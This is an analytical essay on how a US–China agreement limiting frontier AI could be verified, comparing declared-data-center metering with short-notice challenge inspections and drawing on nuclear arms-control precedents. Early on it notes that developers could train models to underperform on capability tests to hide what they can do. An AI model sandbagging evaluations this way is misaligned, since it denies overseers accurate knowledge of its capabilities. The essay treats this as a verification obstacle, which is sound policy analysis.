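# Declared-Site Monitoring and Challenge Inspections in a US–China AI Agreement

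## What a US–China AI deal would have to check

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems. Some researchers, and a growing number of people in the industry, want the two governments to be able to jointly limit that work by capping the size of new systems, slowing their development or pausing it. The two countries have no agreement to do this, but researchers outside government have drafted treaty texts. The hardest problem for these researchers is verification, which is how each party confirms that the other is complying.

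Some verification proposals would put meters on the data centers that each country declares. Others would also add a right to visit any suspected site at short notice, including military bases. Americans who doubt that a deal could work mostly worry that China would hide an AI program. Because both countries want to protect their military sites, a deal would have to address that worry without demanding more access than either government would grant.

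### Why the limits count chips

People want to limit AI capability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. But capability is awkward to write into a treaty. Nobody can measure it until the model exists, the tests require access to the model, and a developer who wants to hide a capability can train the model to do badly on them. Algorithms and finished models are no easier to control, because anyone who has the files can copy them.

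Most proposals set limits on computing, as a stand-in for capability, because it relies on physical chips that an inspector can count. Also, only a few companies can make the advanced chips, and a large training run ties up thousands of them for months and draws a great deal of electricity.

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is its total FLOP:

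total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of the peak achieved × running time

Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training. Large runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of that peak, so one H100 performs roughly 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 100 days on 29,000 chips or about 1,000 days on 2,900. A developer can therefore use fewer chips by training for longer.

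Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Nvidia's later B200 counts as a little over two, and Huawei's Ascend 910C as roughly 0.8. The conversion is crude because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which both matter a lot in training.

A training threshold is the total FLOP above which an agreement bans a training run or requires prior approval. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Those thresholds triggered paperwork, but a treaty threshold could stop a run altogether. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing,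 so the parties would have to keep lowering the threshold. As it fell, smaller hidden data centers could violate it.

Training creates or improves a model, while inference runs an existing one, as when a chatbot answers a question. The same chips do both, so an inspector can learn from a chip count how much work a building could do, but not whether it is doing training or inference. The distinction has also become less clear because reinforcement learning, which now makes up a good part of training, includes inference. The model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the developer's software then adjusts the model according to how the attempts scored.

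### Two ways to cheat

Under the agreement, each government would submit a list of data centers, reporting the location and chips of each one. The listed data centers are called declared sites. A government that wanted to secretly develop AI in breach of the agreement could do so either at a declared site or at one it had left off the list.

A country can misuse a declared site by using some of its chips to train a model above the threshold while the operator says the machines are serving customers. The declared number of chips would still be correct.

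Or it can run an undeclared site, a facility the government never reported, though it has enough AI chips to fall under the agreement. The site could be a tunnel on a military base or an ordinary warehouse in an industrial park with a good power connection.

Continuous metering addresses misuse of declared sites. Permanently installed equipment measures power, network traffic or chip activity, and cameras and seals guard against tampering. How well these measurements can distinguish forbidden training from permitted inference is an open technical question. Metering cannot detect activity at undeclared sites, but it makes those sites harder to equip, because chips monitored by cameras and seals cannot be moved there unnoticed. A cheating government would have to use chips from unreported production, smuggling, or existing stock it left out of its declaration.

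A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a place that one party suspects, whether or not the other declared it. Negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty used the term in the same sense. It is the tool for checking undeclared sites, but it has two inherent weaknesses. First, somebody has to know where to look. States would learn this mainly through national technical means, which are their own satellites, signals interception and other remote collection when used to check compliance. Second, a visit shows only what is at the site at the time. Inspectors who find a hall full of undeclared chips have found a violation, but an empty hall does not rule one out, because the chips may have been moved before they arrived.

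A suspected site may also hold secrets unrelated to AI. Proposals for challenge inspections therefore usually include managed access, negotiated limits on what inspectors see so that they can check compliance without learning those secrets.

Declared-site monitoring and challenge inspections do different jobs, and a deal could include both. People disagree about whether it could leave out the inspections. Those who would settle for monitoring declared sites have to show that a hidden site would be too small to matter or that satellites and spies would find it anyway. Supporters of inspections have to explain why a nuclear power would let foreigners onto a base at a few days' notice, and what the other side should do when it refuses.

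### What the laboratory employees asked for

The most prominent public call for tools of this sort came from employees of the leading AI companies, who published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in late July 2026. By July 29 it had more than 1,200 signatures, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

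Their one request is for Washington to back international work on the tools, both technical and institutional, that would let governments control how fast automated AI development advances. They argue that AI may soon take over AI research and speed it up until no one can understand or control the results. Society may then need more time, they say, but no company or country will slow down alone while its rivals carry on.

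The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now, and they proposed no threshold or treaty. The text mentions neither China nor inspections. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. The experts in Nolan's report raised verification, saying that the laboratories want government-backed rules under which someone can confirm that a slowdown is really happening. Some of the experts pointed to nuclear arms control as the model.

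Automated AI development also complicates a deal based on chips and training thresholds. A company that uses thousands of copies of an existing model for research is doing inference, which a training threshold would not limit, although the threshold would still apply when the company trained a large successor. If automated research is the main worry, a deal might also have to limit the computing used to run models for research, which is harder to measure than the size of a single training run.

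Some have since gone further than the statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI capabilities must improve more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Lifland and colleagues suggested that the United States might begin with rules at home. They argue that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill (to train their own models on) and less worth stealing. To the extent that they are right, some slowing would not require checks on China. It is hard to know how large this effect would be, and it would shrink as Chinese laboratories came to depend less on American work.

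### Where the talks stand

After Trump visited China on May 13–15, 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The dialogue would end a two-year gap in official talks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina. The previous talks, in May 2024, led later that year to an agreement on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new talks would aim to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors, a more modest goal that the two governments can share without inspecting each other.

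China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) reported that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of the existing trade consultations, and that the first session took place during the September 20–23 round in New York and Washington. The trade and finance officials in these talks have no authority over military bases. The militaries have a separate track. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported plans for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces.

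Xi's state visit to Washington followed immediately and produced the formal announcement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the White House and the Chinese State Council, and their versions nearly match. Under both, the governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, hold another session in November, and open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for the technology, while the Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue".

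On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and described the incident channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious events (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

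Trump and Xi met again on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump publicly opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent announced a narrower agreement between the leaders that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of November 28, neither side had explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

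Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed AI chips and export controls among the large disputes that the summit left open. This matters for verification because any honest Chinese declaration of chips would also show Washington how well its export controls have worked.

It is unclear whether the dialogue session due by the end of November took place. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the dialogue should take up next, still listed the next session as scheduled for that month in a caption. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two delegations may have counted their talks there as the session.

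The public record contains even less about verification. Neither the September announcements on AI nor Bessent's reported remarks from November mention verification, declaring data centers, or limiting computing. An alert channel relies on each government to report its own accidents, and exchanging testing methods does not require access to either side's computers.

The nearest thing to a compliance provision appears in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on what the November session might cover by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account belonging to China's state broadcaster. The account argued that the incident channel needs binding terms on which events a country must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't. It did not say how the other country would find out about an unreported incident. Outside government, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views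 aisafetychina summarized in May, favors mutual exchange on incident reports and model evaluation, but wrote that China would not accept being drawn into compliance "frameworks defined unilaterally by the US".

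## The case for metering declared data centers only

The most modest package would open only the data centers that each government has declared. One reason to start there is that the two governments have agreed on so little. As Lee (2026) noted in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, neither side agreed at the September summit to slow anything down. They might accept meters in commercial data centers years before they would let foreign inspectors choose a base to visit.

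No government has proposed this package. Its parts come from several researchers who have worked on monitoring known sites, and at least some of them also want challenge inspections.

### From the list to the commission

Each government would begin by reporting every data center above an agreed size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, or about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. A minimal package would set it much higher, perhaps at 10,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centers of about that size, so a government that left one off its list would risk being caught.

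The draft is still a good guide to how countries would declare their chips. It gives each country 120 days to submit a register of its chips' locations, types, quantities and connections, with serial numbers where possible. Each country must then update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

Inspectors then visit the listed sites to count the chips and seal the racks. They don't have to read every serial number, because a random sample will do. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the same institute, gives the formula:

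chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips but has secretly removed 1,000 of them. Inspectors who look for 300 randomly chosen chips have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 chips are gone, they need to look for about 3,000 to have the same chance. The number they need to check depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the site, so very large data centers are not much harder to check than small ones. But inspectors draw their sample from the register, so checking more chips won't help them find one that was never on it.

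After the count, the meters and cameras run around the clock. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already works this way. It has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place worldwide, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. However, Iraq ran a secret weapons program in the 1980s while the agency was inspecting its declared facilities.

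Sooner or later a seal will break or a camera will go dark for an hour. The operator's government would have to explain the anomaly to a joint commission of officials and engineers from both countries, which could ask for more data or another visit to the same site. Cankaya warns that the equipment won't deter much if a cheater can always blame a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if the other side treats every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya proposes that the two governments test the equipment for typical false alarms and agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends with a finding of either error or malice. Which disclosures to include is still an open question.

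The commission could not send anyone to an undeclared site. Each country would look for undeclared sites with its own satellites, intercepts and informants, as it does now. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that need the suspected country's permission from those that need little or no access. The minimal package relies on the first kind to catch forbidden training runs and on the second to catch hidden data centers.

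### Why start with the declared sites

The main technical argument is that the largest training runs need the largest sites, which are the hardest to hide. At 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need nearly eight years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. Few governments would risk being caught with a hidden site for a model that took so long to train.

But the same site could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 290 days and a 10^24 FLOP run, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, in three days. So the argument works only if the training threshold is high. A government that adopts the MIRI draft's strict threshold can't limit its list to giant data centers, which is why the draft has such a small cutoff for declaring chips.

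Even with a high threshold, the case for metering only declared data centers weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a hidden site of 10,000 chips could do what had taken 90,000. A cheater might also spread the work over several sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that monitoring would have to reach small data centers too. Their assumption is deliberately pessimistic, not a forecast, but if it proves right, a high threshold would leave a large gap in monitoring.

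The argument about access is stronger. Under this package, hosts know in advance which rooms the inspectors will enter and what each instrument will record. They can move unrelated secrets elsewhere before the inspectors arrive, and neither side can use an accusation as a pretext to look around a building it is curious about. A government also never has to choose between opening a sensitive site and looking guilty.

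Under Cankaya's design, the other side would need to see very little. Devices on the network cables convert the traffic into hashes, short strings that identify a piece of data without revealing it, and only the hashes leave the building. Later, the other country picks some of them at random, and the operator has to feed the matching original data into an isolated group of computers on the site. Each side has its own computers in that group, which rerun the work and check it against the rules. A verdict is released only if both sides' results match. An American laboratory could in principle show Chinese inspectors that it had kept to the rules without revealing its model.

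This is much more than a power meter. Cankaya expects coarse measurements such as total FLOP would not be enough to detect covert development, so the simplest version of the package might be inadequate even for the sites it covers.

Supporters can also promise that no foreigner will enter a military base, but only if no base has a large AI data center. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors can visit later without severe security concerns. If an army builds a large data center on a base anyway, the parties must either list it and let foreigners in to install meters, or exempt it, which would give a cheating government a place to put its covert program.

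### How soon it could start

A modest deal should be quicker to negotiate, and the equipment might be quicker to build. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. New security features inside the chips would take years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then produce enough of the new chips to matter. Cankaya wants a system that technicians can add to existing data centers within weeks or months, using parts already on the market, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 percent.

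These are targets for equipment that nobody has yet tested as a complete system. Harack and colleagues themselves classify rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today, though verifiable after five years of serious effort. The two governments could almost immediately exchange lists, count chips and attach seals, but they would not yet know what the chips were doing.

Metering only declared data centers would still have some value. Each government could compare the other's declared total with its own estimates of chip production, imports and smuggling, and a large gap would give its intelligence services a reason to search. Each would also get a warning if the other decided to quit the agreement, because the side quitting would have to break the seals or turn off the cameras.

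Scher and colleagues sketch one hypothetical gradual route of this kind. The two countries would first make limited declarations about their chips, then confidentially disclose the locations and capacities of their data centers every year, then test ways of checking how the chips are used. The full treaty, including challenge inspections, would follow.

Harack and colleagues come closest to the package's division of labor. They want the two sides to cooperate on monitoring inside data centers, and they rely on intelligence to limit how much a state can leave undeclared without being caught. Cankaya's design is for facilities already under monitoring.

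*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western authors and published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, examines how governments could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that others can check. It covers three complementary methods, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues stress that the methods differ in maturity and need more research and testing, which fits a cautious start. Checking claims also suits declared sites, because their owners have made claims about them. However, this work on methods does not amount to a case against challenge inspections.

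### Article VII of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft shows what the monitoring might look like in treaty language. Under Article VII, each country accepts continuous on-site verification of total chip use at its declared sites. Scher and colleagues list six methods that the treaty's technical body could use:

- inspectors who are physically present
- tamper-proof cameras
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic
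- mechanisms on the chips themselves, including remote shutdown
- the operator's own declarations of what the chips are doing
- reruns of declared work, to see whether the declarations were accurate

The technical body can also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster links than inference does. If the body decides that the available methods can't give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods confirm that they stay off. This puts the burden of any weakness in the technology on the owner. Two governments looking for a modest start would probably drop the switch-off rule, along with remote shutdown.

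Article VII also allows lighter treatment of facilities that matter for national security. These might get more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors, and stricter security rules for inspectors who do enter. Scher and colleagues note that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers, some of which exceed the 16-chip limit but have nothing to do with AI. They would still require some way to verify that no forbidden work happens at these sites, and they admit that separate rules could hurt the agreement if a party found them unfair. Suspicion seems to me at least as big a problem as fairness, since the other country will worry most about the sites with the lightest checks.

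Scher and colleagues do not think monitoring declared sites is enough. Article X of the same draft provides for challenge inspections. They argue that if countries merely volunteer their chips for monitoring, the United States and China will each assume the other is hiding some.

### At the factory gates in Votkinsk and Magna

The closest precedent for continuous metering comes from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometers east of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and went on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in closed canisters, so the United States could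 not reliably tell them apart by satellite.

The solution was to station up to 30 American inspectors permanently outside the factory. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. They started work in July 1988. Any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile had to stop on its way out, and the inspectors could measure and weigh it. At Votkinsk, the Americans also had an X-ray machine for the canisters and could have one opened for inspection up to eight times a year. They patrolled the perimeter but had no right to enter the factory.

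The arrangement survived at least one serious dispute. In March 1990, Soviet officials sent missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans X-ray them, because the two sides disagreed about how the new X-ray machine should operate. They settled the dispute, and monitoring continued for the full 13 years that the treaty provided, until May 2001. Americans stayed at Votkinsk under another treaty, START I, until it expired in December 2009.

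Missiles are easier to monitor this way than chips. An SS-25 is about 20 meters long and has to leave through the main gate, but one ordinary truck can carry hundreds of AI chips. The inspectors at Votkinsk also had only one question about each canister, while inspectors at a data center mainly need to know what the machines are doing. Scher and colleagues think that monitoring power, heat and network traffic from the perimeter would provide some clues, but that reasonable assurance would probably also require cameras, mechanisms on the chips or inspectors inside.

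The inspectors at the gates could not see the work inside the plants or anything made at other factories. Other teams visited bases and factories under the INF Treaty, but only those on the agreed lists. In 1990, East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a banned type, which the Soviet Union had supplied before the treaty and left out of its declarations. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. A different company had developed it, so inspectors at Votkinsk would have missed it even if they had still been there.

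American intelligence found Russia's 9M729 missile, which is roughly how the minimal package is supposed to work. But Russia denied the violation for years and kept the missile. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe its limits. Washington had enough evidence to accuse Russia but no way to settle the dispute, and a joint commission on AI could easily end up in the same position over a suspected data center.

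### On the declared bases under New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, dropped the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when they moved a missile or changed its status. Each missile had its own identification number, much as each chip would in an AI agreement.

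Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year to check the data, ten of them at working missile, submarine and bomber bases. The inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice and named the base only after its team had landed. The hosts then had to stop moving missiles in or out. At a missile base, they told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts exposed the missile's front end but kept the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. If the hosts said an object was not a warhead, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

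Inspections of declared sites can still bring foreign officers onto military bases. Under New START, Russian officers inspected some of the most sensitive bases in the United States, and American officers inspected their Russian equivalents. Both governments accepted this because they had chosen what to list and had negotiated what the visitors would see. By early 2023, they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

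The inspectors did not count warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not limit, and they could not visit suspected sites that were not on the list. The two governments could accept that because missile silos and submarines are hard to hide from satellites, and because a few extra missiles would hardly have changed the balance between arsenals that large. It is much less clear that a country could tolerate a few undeclared data centers, particularly if one of them might produce a model well ahead of anything the agreement allowed.

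New START's inspections also stopped while the treaty was still in force. The two countries paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, arguing that Western sanctions prevented its own inspectors from traveling. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads and missiles, but neither could send inspectors to check. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with no successor in place. By then, American officials had relied for almost six years on satellites and other intelligence to watch even the bases Russia had declared.

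## The case for short-notice inspections anywhere

A government that meant to cheat would probably do so away from monitored sites, so people who distrust China's declarations want a right to inspect other sites. Michael Kuiken, a member of the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, voiced this concern at a think-tank event in May 2025. "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," he said of Chinese AI, adding that Americans should always assume so (The Washington Times, 2025). The same month, Vice President JD Vance asked in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat whether China would pause its AI work if the United States did.

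Their doubts would also apply to a treaty, though neither man was discussing one. Someone who believes that the best Chinese work is hidden won't be very reassured by readings that show no violations at the declared data centers.

Beijing has grounds for the same suspicion. In 2024, Kuiken's commission recommended that Congress set up a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at least as well as people across all mental tasks. The original Manhattan Project was kept secret from nearly everyone, including most of Congress. A Chinese official who read the recommendation could reasonably wonder whether the new program would also be secret and hidden on an American military base.

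### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

The best evidence for a wider right comes from Iraq, which joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and agreed to put all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection. Inspectors went twice a year to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad. According to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992), they saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first team into Iraq after the Gulf War, recalled in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from the American national laboratory PNNL, that the earlier inspectors had traveled under heavy escort. Earth banks 30 to 40 meters high, built to protect the site from air attack, blocked their view of the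 rest of the site.

Iraq did some of its secret nuclear weapons work in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) blame the rules more than the inspectors in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol*, a history written for the US Department of Energy. Iraq's safeguards agreement essentially confined inspectors to certain points in declared facilities and gave them little information about nuclear work elsewhere in the country. The system worked well within those limits. Rosenthal and colleagues credit it with deterring countries from diverting declared material, but Iraq mostly used material it had never declared.

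Intelligence services did little better. Hirsch (2004) wrote in *The Nonproliferation Review* that the program was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected. A deal that monitored only declared data centers would leave the search for hidden ones to the same services.

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council authorized the IAEA to inspect any known or suspected nuclear site in the country. Iraq at first denied having any material it could use in a weapon. In May, Perricos's team found that bombs had wrecked every important building at Tuwaitha, and someone had since removed the equipment, burned records and scattered debris to cover the traces. At a second site, Tarmiya, the inspectors couldn't find the equipment either, but they noticed a huge power supply and many identical electrical cabinets. Iraq said the plant made transformers, which would not have required either.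 A veteran of the Manhattan Project looked at the team's photographs and recognized the layout of a plant for calutrons, machines that use giant magnets to separate the uranium for a bomb.

Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which were the magnets, near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team left. A second team followed the magnets to a military camp in June, but Iraq kept the inspectors out for three days, and the magnets were gone by the time they got in.

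Three days later someone located the magnets again, and this time the inspectors arrived unannounced at a large military camp. The guards turned them away, but two inspectors climbed a nearby water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. In July, Iraq admitted to three methods of enriching uranium and to almost 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

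Nobody could impose such terms on the United States or China. Even in Iraq, which had just lost a war and was under sanctions, soldiers refused to open the gates. But the chase is good evidence of what inspections need. The team used aerial photographs to choose which camp to visit, but only people on the ground could bring back proof. A three-day delay gave the Iraqis enough time to hide tonnes of machinery. When they had no warning, they couldn't even cover their trucks properly.

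### How the Additional Protocol widened access

The IAEA and its member states spent the next six years changing the rules. According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol* page, some of the changes needed no new legal authority, such as asking for design information earlier, using satellite images, and testing dust and soil for traces of nuclear work. Wider access needed new authority, and in May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a standard text, the Model Additional Protocol, for countries to add to their existing agreements.

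Inspectors can enter any building on a declared nuclear site in a country that has accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol. They usually must give at least 24 hours' notice, but only two hours if they ask during a routine inspection of the same site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). Under these rules, an inspector at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the building next door and entered it the same morning.

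The rights are weaker away from declared sites. The agency can name any location in the country and ask for access on 24 hours' notice, as the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains. But inspectors may go there only to take environmental samples, and a government that is unable to let them in can offer a neighboring spot or some other means of answering the question, according to Iran Watch's *Is the Additional Protocol Sufficient to Verify Iran's Nuclear Program?*

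That compromise would not work for AI. Sampling is useful because specks of uranium can stay in a building long after the equipment has gone, but training a model leaves no residue for inspectors to find in an empty data hall. AI inspectors would have to see inside the building while the chips were still there, so they would need stronger rights at undeclared sites than the nuclear agency has.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the older nuclear inspection system, which focused on declared facilities, had repeatedly missed undeclared ones, while the system as strengthened by the Additional Protocol had no known major failure. This is encouraging, but only a few countries are known to have attempted a serious violation, and other attempts may have gone undetected. The protocol is also a weak precedent for the US and China. By March 2023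 it was in force in 141 states, but the nuclear powers could choose which parts to accept, and China accepted only those concerning its dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

Baker also notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, which supports starting with declared sites and adding inspections later. But a war exposed Iraq's cheating before Iraq had a bomb, so the IAEA had a chance to learn from its failure. Scher and colleagues think there would be no second chance with AI, because they believe one breakout to superintelligence, anywhere, could kill everyone. People who think that danger is much lower have more reason to start with meters and see how well they work.

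### What a visit would settle about a data center

Remote evidence about a suspected data center will often be ambiguous. Wasil and colleagues note that a cheater could make it harder to interpret by building underground, releasing waste heat into a large body of water, or putting the computers inside a power plant, where their electricity use wouldn't stand out. High power use is also ambiguous, because a site with 10,000 H100s would need roughly 14 megawatts, and so might a factory or an ordinary data center with no AI chips. An inspector inside the building could tell which it was within minutes.

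A right to visit would also help a government that had done nothing wrong. Without it, an accused country could offer only denials and its own photographs. Russia and the United States reached roughly this impasse over the 9M729 missile. A few unresolved accusations like this could end an AI agreement even if both sides were complying.

Short notice makes it much harder for a cheating government to run a hidden site. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes. A well-prepared operator might get them out in a day, though not easily with foreign officials watching the exits. The power lines and cooling plant would stay behind, as the electrical cabinets did at Tarmiya. The government would have to explain why a warehouse needed them, although they would not prove a violation.

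Inspectors would also have to consider obsolete hardware. The United States had given up calutrons decades before Iraq built its own, and Thorne warned inspectors against dismissing a method because it looked obsolete. A covert program might well run on old chips, which Wasil and colleagues mention as a way to avoid customs tracking.

The other side could learn something even from a refused inspection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a treaty could make refusing to cooperate a violation, and that governments could presume a country that refused was hiding a more serious violation. The presumption is weaker at a military base, where a government might refuse in order to protect other secrets.

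### Article X of the MIRI draft

Article X sets out how a challenge inspection would work, starting with where the suspicion comes from.

National intelligence services would pass their leads to a division of the treaty's technical body. Each country would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. Scher and colleagues admit that spies may not be able to see what happens inside a military facility, so their proposal also relies on whistleblowers. Countries would have to offer asylum to anyone who reported a violation in good faith, and to their family. A nondisclosure agreement could not stop an engineer from reporting a hidden data center.

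Under the draft, any country in the agreement could request an inspection on the basis of "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The draft does not define "credible". An Executive Council may then ask for more information, call an inspection or drop the matter. Once it calls one, the host must open the site within 24 hours. During that time, officials from another country can watch the site and search any person or vehicle that leaves. The inspectors in Iraq had to improvise this kind of watch from a water tower.

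The host and the requesting country choose the inspectors from lists drawn up with the technical body, and both must approve them. The inspectors report only what is relevant to the agreement. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year on its territory.

The weak point in Article X is the council, which can approve an inspection only by consensus and whose first members are the United States and China. If Washington asked to inspect a Chinese base, Beijing could block the request by voting no, and Washington could do the same to a Chinese request. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) still describes the council as acting by "unanimous consensus". As written, Article X lets each country inspect only those suspected sites that the other is willing to show, and a government that is violating the agreement has the most reason to refuse.

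The 24-hour deadline and the searches at the gate begin only after the council has called the inspection. A suspect with a seat on the council would also hear of the request before then, while it could still move its chips freely.

A country that voted no would not have broken the agreement, since the agreement gives it the vote. It could also block any formal finding that it had cheated, because the council makes those findings by consensus too. The accuser would have to drop the matter or act alone. Article XII permits sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on a facility when there is credible evidence of a serious violation. The threat of these measures might persuade a suspect to agree to a visit, but relying on it is dangerous between two nuclear powers.

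An earlier version of the treaty did not have this problem. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of 15 that could approve a challenge inspection by simple majority: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. But under that rule, other countries could have sent inspectors to an American or Chinese base over the owner's objections. Scher and colleagues argue that the smaller council reflects where power over AI lies and can act quickly, though it can do so only when its two members agree.

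### Why two countries cannot copy the chemical weapons rule

Scher and colleagues modeled their inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), but the CWC's voting rule is the reverse of theirs. Under the CWC's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can request an inspection "anywhere without delay" in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of all members of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The council may do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the country making the request nor the one facing inspection may vote.

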